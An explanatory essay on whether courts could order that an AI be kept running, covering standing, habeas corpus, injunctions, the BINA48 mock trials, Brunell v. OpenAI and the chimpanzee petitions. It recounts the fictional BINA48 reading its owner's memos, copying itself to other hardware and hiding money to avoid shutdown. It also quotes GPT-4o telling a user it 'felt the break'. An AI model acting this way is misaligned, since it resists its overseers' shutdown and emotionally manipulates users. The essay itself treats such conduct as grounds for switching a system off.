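# Nonhuman personhood lawsuits and court orders against switching off an AI

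## What a court would need before ordering that an AI be kept running

In a nonhuman personhood lawsuit, someone asks a court to treat an animal, a river or another nonhuman entity as a legal person, which means that it can hold at least some legal rights or duties. Advocates in New York have brought such cases for chimpanzees and an elephant, and several other countries have granted rivers legal personhood. In 2026, a man brought such a case for artificial intelligence. In *Brunell v. OpenAI*, he asked a Vermont court to stop the company behind ChatGPT from altering software in which he said four beings lived.

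If a developer decides to shut down an AI system, or a government tells it to, someone might ask a judge to forbid the shutdown. The request could come from a user who has grown attached to a chatbot, an advocacy group, or a person the system has persuaded to help. An order delaying the shutdown by even a few weeks might be too long a delay if the system is dangerous, but it might prevent a serious wrong if the system has interests that the law ought to protect. A judge hearing an emergency request would probably not know which kind of system she was dealing with, and the tests she would have to apply were developed for cases about human prisoners, wildlife habitats and ordinary business disputes.

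### Four acts that "shutdown" can mean

Most of a trained AI model is its weights, the stored numbers that training produces. To run the model, a computer loads the weights and calculates with them. A developer can withdraw a model from its users but keep running it in-house. It can also suspend the model by stopping it but keeping the weights and any saved state, so that someone could restart it later. Deletion means destroying every copy of the weights, so that nobody can restart the model. Modification means retraining or updating the system so that it behaves differently.

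Modification is hard to classify because it amounts to suspending the old version if the developer keeps a copy of the old weights, but to deleting that version and replacing it with something similar if the developer overwrites them. Developers routinely withdraw and modify models, so an order against either act would greatly interfere with ordinary business, while an order against deletion alone might cost little more than storage. Deletion is hardly possible for a model whose weights anyone can download, since the developer can erase only its own copies.

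### Property and persons

Most legal systems divide the world into subjects, which hold rights and duties, and objects, which do not. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, report that AI systems count as objects in every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter. Objects can have owners, and the owner of a closed commercial model is in practice the company that trained it, which holds the weights on servers it owns or rents and treats them as a trade secret. An owner may stop using its property or destroy it, so long as it breaks no duty to someone else, such as a contract with a customer. This default applies whether or not copyright covers a file of numbers that no human wrote, a question on which lawyers disagree. A user typically has permission to use the service but no share in the weights.

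Naming an object in the title of a lawsuit does not change its legal status. American courts have heard cases such as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). As Alexander and colleagues point out, this gave the casks no rights; naming the object lets a court decide who may possess it when its owner is absent or unknown.

An AI would have to become a legal person to stop being an object in law. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) distinguishes natural persons, whom the law recognises simply because they are human, from juridical persons, which are nonhuman entities such as companies to which the law grants certain rights and duties. States have extended juridical personality to temples in India, a river in New Zealand and the ecosystem of Ecuador. Chesterman argues that most legal systems could grant personality to AI but none has to, and that all of them should refrain for now,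 partly because a manufacturer could avoid liability through a synthetic person that owns nothing.

The kind of personhood a petitioner asks for matters a good deal. Alexander and colleagues call juridical persons "fictional" because the law creates them, so a legal body can also end them. On their account, natural persons exist independently of any legal act, and recognition as one brings a right to life and freedom from slavery under the law of most states. A company is a juridical person that can own property and sue, but its shareholders can vote to dissolve it. Corporate-style personhood might therefore allow an AI to sue without giving it any right against deletion.

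### Standing, and capacity to sue

Standing is the requirement that whoever sues has an injury, caused by the defendant, that the court can remedy. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992) is the standard statement of the rule for federal courts. Wildlife groups had challenged a rule that freed federal agencies from consulting about endangered species when they funded projects abroad. Under Justice Scalia's opinion, a plaintiff needs an "injury in fact" that is concrete, personal to the plaintiff, and actual or imminent. The injury must be fairly traceable to the defendant's conduct, and it must be likely, not speculative, that a favourable decision would redress it.

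The groups relied on two of their members. Joyce Kelly had visited the habitat of the Nile crocodile in 1986 and hoped to go back and see one. Amy Skilbred had been to Sri Lanka in 1981 and hoped to return to see the elephants and leopards. When a lawyer asked when she would go, she mentioned the civil war and said not next year. The Court accepted that the wish to observe a species is a real interest, even for purely aesthetic reasons, but it held that the plaintiff must be among the injured and that "some day" intentions fall short of imminent injury. Someone who talks to one chatbot every evening would have a stronger case than Kelly or Skilbred did, because that person would suffer the loss directly and on a specific date. But a judge who granted relief for that loss would be protecting the user rather than the AI.

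Congress cannot remove the injury requirement by statute. The statute in *Lujan* allowed any person to sue, but the Court held that plaintiffs still needed a concrete injury of their own. A law that let any citizen sue in federal court on behalf of an AI would face the same objection. A law that let the AI itself sue might fare better. Meltzer (2020), in *Can AI Sue in Federal Court?*, reads two appeals-court decisions about animals as showing that Article III of the Constitution, the source of the standing rules, does not restrict plaintiffs to humans. He argues that nonhumans still need a statute authorising them to sue, and that Congress should pass one for superintelligent AI, in part to improve humanity's own odds of survival. Article III does not govern state courts, which have their own standing rules.

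Capacity is a separate requirement that the law allow a party to appear in a lawsuit at all. Under Rule 17 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, reprinted in *Title IV. Parties (Rules 17-25)* (Elias, Muller, Rantanen and colleagues, 2026), an individual's capacity depends on the law of that individual's home, and a corporation's depends on the law under which it organised. For nearly all other parties, capacity depends on the law of the state where the court sits. An AI system would presumably fall into that last group, so a state legislature that denied capacity to AI systems might keep them out of the federal courts in that state as well as its state courts.

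### Guardians and next friends

A party who cannot sue alone needs a human representative, such as a guardian or a next friend. A court or statute appoints a guardian to make decisions or bring claims for another. A next friend needs the court's permission to sue on the party's behalf, but no prior appointment. Rule 17 provides for both, but only on behalf of "a minor or an incompetent person", and Meltzer notes that the federal appeals court for the western states has read those words to exclude animals.

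The U.S. Supreme Court set the limits on volunteers in *Whitmore v. Arkansas* (1990). Ronald Simmons, who had murdered sixteen people, refused to appeal his death sentences. Jonas Whitmore, another inmate on Arkansas's death row, tried to appeal in his place, both on his own account and as Simmons's next friend. The Court rejected both attempts. It held that a next friend must adequately explain why the real party cannot appear, such as mental incompetence or lack of access to a court, and must be truly dedicated to that party's best interests. It added that lower courts had suggested also requiring some significant relationship between the two. The volunteer bears the burden of proof, because the courts do not want "intruders or uninvited meddlers" running other people's cases. Whitmore could not act as next friend because Simmons was competent and had made a knowing, intelligent and voluntary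 choice not to appeal.

These conditions apply oddly to a chatbot. A next friend could easily argue that the system lacks access to a court, since the developer controls every channel through which it could reach one. Mental incapacity is harder to argue, at least for a system that can draft a legal brief, and it is in tension with the claim that the same system has a mind rich enough to deserve rights. If the system says, when asked, that it accepts being shut down, that reply might defeat the next friend outright under the logic of *Whitmore*. The next friend could respond that the waiver isn't voluntary because the developer trained the system to give it, but no human precedent fits that argument very well.

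Whitmore lost, but his petition held up the execution for more than thirteen months. Arkansas had set it for 16 March 1989, and the U.S. Supreme Court granted a stay while it considered the petition. On 24 April 1990, it ruled that he had no standing. Judges take exceptional care over death sentences and would be unlikely to show the same patience over software today, but a litigant who only wants delay may not need to win.

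### Habeas corpus

Habeas corpus is a court procedure that makes a custodian justify holding someone. New York's version shows why it attracted animal advocates. Section 7002 of the state's civil practice law, published by the New York State Senate as *Petition*, lets any person "illegally imprisoned or otherwise restrained in his liberty" or anyone acting on that person's behalf petition a court without first notifying the custodian. The section doesn't require the custodian to be a government, so in principle it covers a private zoo, a laboratory or a company.

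Under section 7003, published by the New York State Senate as *When the writ shall be issued*, the judge must deny the petition if it appears from the documents that the detention is lawful. Otherwise the judge must issue the writ without delay or, if the petitioner does not demand that the custodian produce the detainee or the facts are beyond dispute, make an order to show cause, which requires the other side to appear and explain why the court should not grant the request. An order to show cause does not decide the merits, though a petitioner can easily present it as a victory. A judge who wrongly refuses the writ owes the detained person $1,000.

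The federal procedure is also quick. According to Elias and colleagues' *Habeas Corpus (Sections 2241-2255)* (2026), the statute gives the custodian three days to respond, or up to twenty for good cause, and normally requires a hearing within five days of the response. But it mostly covers people in government custody, or in custody that violates federal law, so it is a poor fit for a model on a company's servers.

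Habeas corpus is an odd remedy in state court too, because it ends in release, and it is unclear what release would mean for a file of weights. One answer would be to give a copy to a sympathiser, but for a dangerous system that would be about the worst option. The two New York sections also do not automatically prohibit altering or erasing the detainee while the case is pending, so a petitioner who feared deletion would want an injunction as well.

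### Injunctions and restraining orders

A preliminary injunction is an order to do or not do something while a lawsuit is pending. Under the U.S. Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), plaintiffs must show that they are likely to succeed on the merits, that they are likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order (harm that money or a later judgment cannot put right), that the balance of hardships favours them, and that an injunction is in the public interest.

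*Winter* concerned possible harm to nonhumans on one side and a security claim on the other. Environmental groups wanted to restrict the Navy's use of sonar in training off southern California, in waters with at least 37 species of marine mammals. The lower court had ordered the Navy, among other things, to shut off its sonar whenever a marine mammal came within 2,200 yards. The appeals court counted 564 physical injuries and 170,000 behavioural disturbances in the Navy's own projections. The Navy replied that forty years of training there had not produced one documented injury.

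The Supreme Court held that a mere possibility of irreparable harm does not justify a preliminary injunction, because such an injunction is "an extraordinary remedy never awarded as of right". It also ruled that even if the plaintiffs had shown irreparable harm, the public interest in a trained fleet plainly outweighed it. The majority deferred to senior officers about what training required and did not consider the question close. The harm it weighed was mainly to the plaintiffs' interest in studying, photographing and watching the animals, and nobody weighed the whales' own interests.

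An AI petitioner could try to distinguish the case on two grounds. The Court deferred to military judgment, and judges don't owe a company's safety team the same deference. The Court also thought it relevant that the Navy was not starting a new activity with completely unknown effects, whereas nobody can yet say with confidence whether deleting an advanced AI system harms anyone. The petitioner would still have to show that harm is likely. Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have let a very strong legal claim make up for a weaker showing of harm, an approach known as the sliding scale. Brown and Fazio observe that the majority never directly addressed whether that approach survives.

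When even a preliminary injunction would come too late, a litigant can ask for a temporary restraining order (TRO), a short emergency order that a judge can sometimes issue before hearing the other side. Before a judge can do that, Rule 65, in Elias and colleagues' *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* (2026), requires a sworn statement of specific facts that clearly show immediate and irreparable injury "to the movant", the party making the request. A user could swear to his own loss, but not so easily to the AI's unless the AI were already a party. An order issued without notice lasts at most fourteen days, though the judge can extend it for the same period for good cause. The other side can move to dissolve it on two days' notice.

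The same rule requires whoever obtains a TRO or preliminary injunction to post security, in an amount the judge thinks proper, to cover the other side's losses if the order turns out to have been wrong. Storing one archived copy of a model is cheap, but keeping a large model running for months on chips the company wants for something else is expensive, and the bond could be more than most petitioners can afford. A presidential document of March 2025, the Office of the Federal Register's *Memorandum on Ensuring the Enforcement of Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 65(c)*, concerns this requirement. The order must also describe in reasonable detail the acts it forbids. "Do not shut it down" would probably fail, because the company couldn't tell whether it may withdraw, pause or update the model. An order also binds anyone with notice of it who acts in concert with the company, which could include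 the cloud provider whose machines hold the weights.

### Constitutional rights and private companies

A petitioner suing a private developer cannot bypass the statutes by arguing that deletion takes a life or a liberty without due process of law. That argument fails even if the judge accepts that the AI is a person, because the Constitution mostly restrains governments. According to Rutherglen (2008), apart from Prohibition, which was repealed, the only provision to regulate private action directly is the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

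A company does not become part of the government by working closely with it. In 2019 the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a private corporation the city had designated to run public access television channels in Manhattan was not a state actor and so was not bound by the First Amendment (Constitutional Law Reporter, 2019). A private body can become a state actor when it exercises powers that were traditionally and exclusively the government's. According to Justia's summary of *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), a government licence, a contract, a monopoly or extensive regulation is not enough by itself. A closely regulated AI developer with defence contracts would therefore remain a private party for these purposes.

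Against a private party, that leaves the Thirteenth Amendment, which would require a court to find that software can be a slave, and the ordinary law of contract, tort, statutes and state habeas corpus. If a government orders the shutdown, other constitutional claims become available, but the court would also have to weigh the government's reasons for the order, and *Winter* suggests that a security reason can carry great weight.

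### Six questions for any petition

A petition brought for the AI itself has to get past six questions.

1. Is there an identifiable entity? One set of weights can serve millions of conversations at once, and the character a user knows may consist of those weights plus a chat history and some stored notes. If the plaintiff is the character, withdrawing the service may end it although every weight survives. If the plaintiff is the model, the same withdrawal may cost it nothing.

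2. Is that entity a legal person? A judge could extend the category or could leave the decision to the legislature, and a legislature may already have answered.

3. Who may speak for it? Two users might want opposite things for the same model, and the developer could say that it knows the system best.

4. What right does the shutdown threaten? Personhood is a capacity to hold rights. The petitioner still has to name a particular one that this defendant is about to violate, or there are no merits on which to succeed.

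5. Is the harm irreparable? The answer may differ for each of the four acts, and for a suspended system the developer can offer to restart it if the petitioner wins.

6. Do the other side's interests and the public's outweigh the harm?

A person who sues over his own loss does not have to establish that the AI is a person or who represents it, so his case is easier to bring, but it is also narrower. A judge need not take the questions in order. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court found the balance of interests decisive and never ruled on whether the plaintiffs' legal claim was likely to succeed. A judge facing credible evidence that an AI system is dangerous could do the same, without deciding what the system is.

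## Two requests made for AI systems: the BINA48 mock trials and Brunell v. OpenAI

On 16 September 2003, at the International Bar Association's conference in San Francisco, the lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt asked a mock court to stop a fictional company, Exabit Corporation, from disconnecting a fictional computer called BINA48. She argued the case again in Florida two years later. The computer lost both times, though the San Francisco audience and one of the two Florida judges would have granted the injunction. More than twenty years after the first mock trial, Seth Brunell filed a similar request in a real court in Vermont, and a judge refused it the same day.

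### San Francisco, 2003

The organisers supposed that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2020. According to the Law Gazette, the speakers considered what a lawyer should do if such a computer wanted to stop people from turning it off, reprogramming it without its consent or causing it pain in experiments. In the story, the company Exabit had trained BINA48 to handle customer-service calls, empathise with callers and pass for human. In *Man And The Machines* (2004), an account of the trial, the computer scans confidential memos, learns that the company plans to shut it down and build a new model from its parts, and emails local lawyers for help. *Plaintiff's Brief* (2006), a published version of Rothblatt's later argument in Florida, reproduces an email in which BINA48 writes "I love every day that I live" and offers to pay its lawyer. BINA48 had saved more than $10,000 by moonlighting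 as a researcher for Google Answers, a paid question-answering service.

The story assumed some things that a real petitioner would have to prove. BINA48 ran on known hardware and had one continuous personality, so the plaintiff's identity was clear. It also chose and paid its own lawyer, so there was no question of whether a volunteer could speak for it. The two sides still disputed whether it could feel anything and whether the law gave it any way to bring a case.

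Rothblatt's main claim was battery, the tort of harmful or offensive contact with another person, and she pleaded emotional distress and animal cruelty as alternatives. She drew on California's laws about the care of patients who would die if disconnected from life support, and on animal cruelty laws, which protect creatures that are not legal persons. Neither analogy fully supports her claim, because a patient on life support is already a legal person, and prosecutors usually enforce cruelty laws, which protect animals without giving them a right to sue.

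She also argued that BINA48 met the requirements for a preliminary injunction. The harm was imminent, money could not make up for lost awareness and lifetime, and BINA48 would probably win on the merits. She added that a delay would not materially harm Exabit, because the computer was still doing its job. That last argument would be much harder to make for a large model today, and it would fail if the developer was shutting the system down because it had become dangerous.

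The lawyer for the computer said that it deserved rights once it was intelligent enough to show initiative, and the company replied that a computer can only simulate feelings. Both could be right about the same machine, because they were partly addressing different questions. The battery claim doesn't strictly require feelings, since a surgeon can commit battery on an unconscious patient, but it does require that there be a person to touch.

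The audience, acting as the jury, voted for the injunction, but Joseph McMenamin, the lawyer who played the judge, overruled the vote. In a real American court, a judge, not a jury, would decide whether to grant an injunction. In his ruling, quoted in Fonseca-Klein's *Charlie Fairfax v. BINA48*, McMenamin did not think that any legislature had created standing for the computer, and he very much doubted that a court could do so "in the absence of the legislature".

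McMenamin then stayed his own order so that Rothblatt could appeal, joking that almost any court would be higher than his. The Law Gazette took this to mean that Exabit could not turn the computer off in the meantime, and *Plaintiff's Brief* describes the stay as effectively granting the relief he had just refused. A real judge would have had to issue a separate injunction lasting until the appeal was over, because suspending a refusal leaves no order in force against the company. American judges can do that, and a judge who thinks that the law is against the petitioner but that the question deserves a higher court might well do so. The petitioner would then lose but still get months of delay, much as Jonas Whitmore did for Ronald Simmons.

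### Florida, 2005

The rerun took place on 10 December 2005 in Melbourne, Florida, at a colloquium on the law of "transhuman persons". Terasem Movement, which Rothblatt had helped to found, hosted the colloquium. Rothblatt again represented BINA48, and Susan Fonseca-Klein represented Exabit.

By then, BINA48 had lost its appeals in California and learned from internet phone calls that Exabit was about to decommission it. It had transferred its program and memory to a second Exabit computer in Florida, displacing the standby software there, and had raised its savings to $88,000 to cover its legal fees. Rothblatt relied on the move to Florida to get into federal court, which can hear disputes between parties from different states. A security team at an AI company would describe the events in the plaintiff's account as a system reading its owner's communications and taking over its owner's hardware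 to avoid being shut down, which is a fairly good argument for switching it off.

Rothblatt kept the claims of battery and emotional distress, now under Florida law, and added two constitutional ones. She argued that Exabit was enslaving BINA48 in violation of the Thirteenth Amendment and violating its right to due process under the Fourteenth. She also asked the court not to permit racial discrimination against BINA48 on the basis of its "substrate", the material its mind ran on. The slavery claim could be brought against a private company such as Exabit, but a real federal court later rejected the same claim for captive orcas. The due process claim would have been weak even if BINA48 had been human, because the Fourteenth Amendment restricts state governments, not private companies.

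Fonseca-Klein's main answer was that both amendments protect persons and citizens, and that a machine is neither. She cited a Georgia appeals court that had quoted *Roe v. Wade* for the view that "person" in the Fourteenth Amendment does not include the unborn. She argued that if the Constitution leaves out the unborn, it must also leave out a computer, which is biologically further removed from us. This argument is weak because courts have treated companies as persons under the Fourteenth Amendment since the nineteenth century, and a company has no biology. The U.S. Supreme Court has since overruled *Roe*, although it did not decide whether a fetus is a constitutional person.

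Her argument about the tort claims was better. Florida's statutes define "person" to include children, firms, trusts, corporations and other groups, but they do not mention machines. Neither Congress nor the Florida legislature had given a machine any status except as property. BINA48 therefore had no claim for battery, and without a claim it could not get an injunction. A judge can accept this argument without deciding whether the computer is conscious, which is probably why arguments like it appeal to judges.

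Judge David Silverman, speaking for the court, denied the motion. He said that existing law bound him to deny BINA48 standing, and that its supporters could not expect to win in court without "a change in the consciousness of flesh and blood voting people". He thought that a national debate would have to come first and that the hearing might help start it. Both mock courts left the matter to legislatures, although Silverman was much more sympathetic to a future change in the law.

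Anthony Dutton, the other judge, would have granted the injunction, "not knowing for sure whether this is a person of consciousness". His one condition was that Exabit could return to ask for a temporary shut-off, at a time to be negotiated and agreed, if it had evidence that BINA48 was acting illegally or deliberately harming the company's business. Both judges agreed to send the case to an appeals court.

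Dutton's order is the more interesting of the two because it is meant to protect a machine that might be conscious while keeping it under control. He resolved the doubt about consciousness in the machine's favour, which a real federal court could hardly do after *Winter*. His exception for misconduct is too slow and too narrow for a dangerous system. The company has to gather evidence, return to court and agree a time while the system goes on running. The exception also covers only what the system is already doing, but a developer might find in testing that a model would behave badly in a situation that has not yet come up. An order that let the company suspend the system at once, keep the weights and justify the suspension to the judge afterwards would protect BINA48 almost as well and be much safer.

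In a third mock trial, in December 2006, the computer was this time the defendant. In Fonseca-Klein's account of the facts, a man named Charlie Fairfax has bought a BINA48 system and made $10 million by selling points from an online game. He threatens to unplug the computer. He claims that it then moved the money to an account he cannot reach, and it transfers itself to online storage. Fairfax sued BINA48 for breach of contract, and Fonseca-Klein, now defending the computer, asked the court to dismiss the case for lack of jurisdiction over it. Both sides accepted that no court or statute had ever recognised BINA48 as a person. On those facts it is hard to see how Fairfax could sue it at all. If a system cannot go to court to stop its owner from unplugging it, he cannot sue it for stealing from him either, and would have to look for a human or a company to blame.

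### Brunell's motions in Vermont

Brunell had none of the advantages that Rothblatt's story gave BINA48. The Vermont Superior Court's *Seth Brunell v. Open AI Opco, LLC* (2026) records that he filed three motions for an emergency protective order on 4 March 2026. He asked the court to act before hearing from OpenAI and prohibit the company from altering its large language model. He said he had identified four entities in the software, named Alara, Lyra, Kael and Ember, and that the planned changes would harm or destroy them. His evidence was his chat logs. Judge Daniel Richardson signed an order denying all three motions at 6:09 that evening.

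Richardson began with the test for emergency relief, which in Vermont is close to the federal one. The threatened injury must be "to the applicant", who here was Brunell. Brunell said he would suffer from losing contact with the four entities, but his motion rested mainly on what the entities themselves would lose.

Richardson dealt with Brunell's own loss in a footnote. He wrote that access to OpenAI's platform is a matter of contract and that any harm Brunell claimed for himself seemed to be interrupted income. Brunell had offered no evidence of what that income was. A court can also compensate lost income later with money, so the harm was not irreparable. This reasoning is a little hasty, because Richardson mentions the loss of contact in the order, which is not obviously a loss of money, but does not discuss whether it could be irreparable. A judge would at least have to answer that question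 if a user said under oath that he was about to lose a companion and claimed no income from it.

The four entities raised what Richardson called a threshold problem. Brunell claimed to act as their guardian, but no legal relationship existed between him and them. Richardson set aside the "substantial question" of whether chat logs could demonstrate that autonomous entities existed. He then listed what the motion took for granted:

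- that the entities were autonomous beings,
- that they had free will,
- that they had rights which would override OpenAI's right to control its software and its business,
- that they had the capacity to make Brunell their representative, and
- that Brunell had the legal right to bring a claim for them.

A petitioner has to establish the items on this list before a judge reaches the usual factors, and evidence on one item may not help with the next. In *The Ethics and Challenges of Legal Personhood for AI*, Forrest defines sentience for AI as a combination of self-awareness and an intelligence that can solve new problems. Test results might meet part of that definition, but they would not establish who should represent the system. Chat logs are poor evidence even on the first item, because a language model can write in the voice of a character named Lyra whether or not the name refers to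 anything in the software.

Richardson added that even if the court overlooked all of this, Brunell was not a licensed lawyer and wanted to bring claims for "someone/something else". Richardson relied on the general rule that a party cannot raise another person's legal rights, and on a Vermont standing test. That test cites *Lujan*, so a petitioner in Vermont faces much the same requirement as one in federal court.

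Hiring a lawyer would have solved only part of this problem, because the client still has to be someone whose rights are at stake. The rule against raising another person's rights is self-imposed by judges, so federal courts can relax it for a plaintiff who has an injury of his own, a close relationship with the absent party and a good explanation of why that party cannot sue. Brunell could have tried to fit within that exception or asked to act as a next friend, a route that the order does not discuss. Either way, the entities would have needed rights, and no statute or earlier case gave them any.

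Richardson held that Brunell lacked standing to bring the entities' claims and that Brunell's own claims did not meet the test for emergency relief. He did not hold that an AI system can never be a legal person, and he did not rule on whether OpenAI's software contained anyone. He added that the matter needed, at the very least, a hearing at which OpenAI could reply, and that he would schedule one on a preliminary injunction once Brunell had served OpenAI with the court papers. This was the ordinary next step in a lawsuit, though it could be publicised as a court agreeing to hear whether AI beings deserve protection.

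No later hearing, ruling or transfer to federal court appears to have become public by December 2026, and it is unclear whether Brunell ever served the company. The order does not give a date for the software changes. If OpenAI made them within days or weeks of the order, the refusal of emergency relief in effect decided the case, at least for anyone who believed the changes would destroy the four entities. The mock court in San Francisco had reached much the same conclusion about standing, but McMenamin meant to keep the computer running during the appeal, while Richardson left OpenAI free to make the changes.

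### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

Brunell went to court nineteen days after the date OpenAI had set for retiring GPT-4o, a version of ChatGPT to which many users had become deeply attached. The order doesn't name the model in which he found his four entities, so the timing may be a coincidence. GPT-4o's users had already delayed a withdrawal without going to court.

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5. *Amid Lawsuits, OpenAI Says It Will Retire "Reckless" Model Linked to Deaths* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a user revolt that quickly led the company to bring the model back. OpenAI explained that some paying subscribers had said they needed more time and preferred the model's warmth. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4o by 13 February. Users protested again, many under the hashtag #keep4o, but this time the company went ahead.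 The first protest had kept the model available for about another six months, far more than Brunell obtained from the court in Vermont.

OpenAI noted that only 0.1 per cent of its users still chose GPT-4o each day. Harrison Dupré points out that, with a reported 800 million weekly users, that could still mean hundreds of thousands of people. If one in ten thousand of them filed a motion like Brunell's, judges around the country would receive dozens in the same few weeks. Most would presumably fail for the reasons Richardson gave, but one judge who disagreed would be enough to keep the model running for a while.

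GPT-4o was also the subject of nearly a dozen lawsuits whose plaintiffs alleged that it had drawn users into delusions, self-harm and in some cases suicide. A judge whom users asked to keep the model running would have had to weigh those allegations as part of the public interest. Those users and the plaintiffs might even have relied on the same kind of evidence. The family of Austin Gordon, who killed himself, included transcripts from after the model's return in August in their complaint against OpenAI. GPT-4o's replies in them include claims that it too had "felt the break" and that GPT-5 did not love Gordon the way it did. A petitioner could present such a passage as a sign of a mind that suffers when a company switches it off, while Gordon's family saw it as the output of a dangerous product. A judge could not tell from the transcript alone whether the model had felt anything, but she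 could see how such words might affect a user.

### A lawyer for LaMDA, and other filings

Blake Lemoine came closer than Brunell to getting proper legal representation for an AI. In June 2022 Lemoine, an engineer at Google, published conversations with LaMDA, an unreleased Google chatbot that he believed was sentient. He told *Wired* that LaMDA had asked him to find it a lawyer, that he had invited one to his house, and that LaMDA had talked with the lawyer and chosen to retain him. Lemoine said the lawyer began filing papers on LaMDA's behalf and Google responded with a cease-and-desist letter. Google denied sending one. No court filing in LaMDA's name seems to have surfaced. Google fired Lemoine that July.

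In the BINA48 story, a computer hires a lawyer and the case begins, but LaMDA's supposed lawyer would have faced more obstacles. Retaining a lawyer requires a contract, and a system that is legally property cannot make one, so a court would not have recognized LaMDA as his client unless he first won the argument about personhood. He also depended on Lemoine to reach LaMDA, and Google could end that access at any time. It was also unclear what LaMDA wanted. When a *Washington Post* reporter asked whether it thought of itself as a person, it answered that it did not. Lemoine said she had treated it like a robot and it had given her the answer she wanted. If so, LaMDA may also have asked for a lawyer because Lemoine wanted it to.

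People have also named AI systems in legal papers for other purposes. Stephen Thaler applied for patents on inventions he attributed to his AI system, DABUS. PC Gamer's *Another middle finger to our robot overlords* reports that he wrote in the space for the inventor's surname that artificial intelligence had generated the invention, and that he submitted a sworn oath on the system's behalf. The patent office refused, and the courts agreed that an AI is not an "individual" who can be an inventor. Thaler sued in his own name over patents he wanted for himself, so he had his own interest to defend, and the judges never had to decide whether he could speak for DABUS.

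The closest thing to a lawsuit by an AI itself came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents launched in early 2026, where an agent announced that it was suing its human. The Express Tribune's *Moltbook Mirror* lists its grievances, including unpaid overtime, emotional distress and having to debug code around the clock without a "molt day" off. Artificial Lawyer's *Moltbook* (2026) dismisses what looked like the resulting lawsuit as a stunt, since an agent is neither a person nor a company. It also points out that users write their agents' personas, often hoping the agents will do something worth sharing.

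The betting site Polymarket also ran a market on whether a Moltbook agent would sue a human in an American court by 28 February 2026. Under the terms that Struct's *moltbook ai agent sues a human by feb 28* reproduces, a suit that a human filed explicitly for an agent would count, even if a judge dismissed it for lack of standing. About 1,400 traders took part, and the trading volume reached $663,000. In late trades "Yes" cost 99.9 cents on the dollar, so those traders apparently believed that someone had filed a qualifying suit. Anyone who held enough "Yes" shares had a financial reason to file one, whatever they thought about the agent. A judge who learned of the bet could reject such a person under *Whitmore*, which requires a next friend to be truly dedicated to the other party's interests.

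## The chimpanzee petitions in New York, 2013 to 2018

The Nonhuman Rights Project, an American animal rights group, filed its first lawsuits in December 2013, asking judges in three New York counties to free four chimpanzees named Tommy, Kiko, Hercules and Leo. Unlike Seth Brunell, who went to court by himself with his chat logs as evidence, the group had lawyers, about a hundred pages of expert testimony and a plan for years of litigation. Every petition failed, but the group won an injunction for Tommy and a hearing for Hercules and Leo, even though no court found that a chimpanzee is a person.

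### One right, in state courts

Steven Wise, the lawyer who founded the group, had been writing about legal rights for animals since the 1990s. He wanted judges to reclassify at least some animals from legal things to legal persons, and he asked for a single right, bodily liberty. In the Nonhuman Rights Project's *Verified Petition* (2015) for Hercules and Leo, the lawyers objected to "the fact they are detained at all". The petitions did not allege that anyone had broken an animal welfare law or that a cage was too small. A judge therefore could not dispose of the case by ordering a bigger cage, but a sympathetic judge also had no modest way to help.

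Wise chose state courts because much of their law is common law, which judges developed case by case and can change without a legislature. He relied mainly on *Byrn v. New York City Health & Hospitals Corp.* (1972), in which New York's highest court treated legal personhood as a question of policy, not biology. But *Byrn* also supports the other side, because the court said that in most instances the policy question is for the legislature to decide, as Jaffe pointed out in *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Stanley* (2015).

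The evidence came from nine experts on primates and animal minds. Wise (2017), in *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, lists 28 abilities they attributed to chimpanzees, including remembering particular events, planning, making tools and understanding what others experience. He considered autonomy the most important because New York courts have described habeas corpus as protecting individual autonomy and free choice, and he argued that an autonomous animal should therefore be able to use it.

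### Habeas corpus and the Somerset case

Habeas corpus suited this plan because New York lets outsiders petition on a prisoner's behalf, and its statute does not define "person". A petitioner who loses can often try again before another judge, because the usual rule against bringing the same case twice does not apply.

The writ had also famously been used to fight slavery. Charles Stewart had brought James Somerset, an enslaved man, to England, where Somerset escaped. Stewart's men recaptured him and put him on a ship bound for Jamaica. Somerset's godparents applied for habeas corpus, and Lord Mansfield, the chief justice of the King's Bench, ordered the captain to produce him. Mansfield heard months of argument and freed Somerset in June 1772.

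Mansfield issued the writ before deciding whether English law let Stewart hold Somerset as a slave. Wise's group relied on that sequence when it told the New York courts that earlier judges had issued writs for petitioners whom the law did not yet recognise as persons, so a judge could summon the custodian first and decide on personhood afterwards. This is a good argument for holding a hearing but a weaker one for releasing a chimpanzee, because Mansfield ruled that no English law allowed a master to carry a slave out of the country by force, and nobody in his court doubted that Somerset was human.

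### Three petitions in one week

The group filed a petition for Tommy on 2 December 2013. He was 26 and lived alone in a cage on a trailer sales lot in Gloversville. The judge heard Wise's side, decided that the habeas statute does not cover chimpanzees and refused to sign an order.

Kiko, a former animal actor, lived in a cement building in Niagara Falls. The judge there also held a hearing and refused the petition. An appeals court upheld the refusal on 2 January 2015 for a different reason. It held that habeas corpus leads to release, whereas the group wanted to move Kiko to a sanctuary, which the court regarded as a change in the conditions of his confinement. It did not decide whether he was a person.

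Hercules and Leo were at Stony Brook University, part of the state university system, where researchers had used them since 2010 to study how primates move. The judge in their county denied the petition without a hearing. An appeals court then dismissed the group's appeal because New York gives no automatic right to appeal an order that a judge made, or refused to make, after hearing from only one side.

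### An injunction for Tommy

While Tommy's appeal was pending, the group feared that his owner, Patrick Lavery, would take him to Florida. Wise told the court in *Attorney Affidavit in Support of Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that Lavery had a home there, owned trailers that could carry a chimpanzee, and had told reporters he had a place in Florida for Tommy's retirement. Lavery had also decided not to file a brief in the appeal. When Wise asked for a promise to keep Tommy in New York until the case was over, Lavery's lawyer refused.

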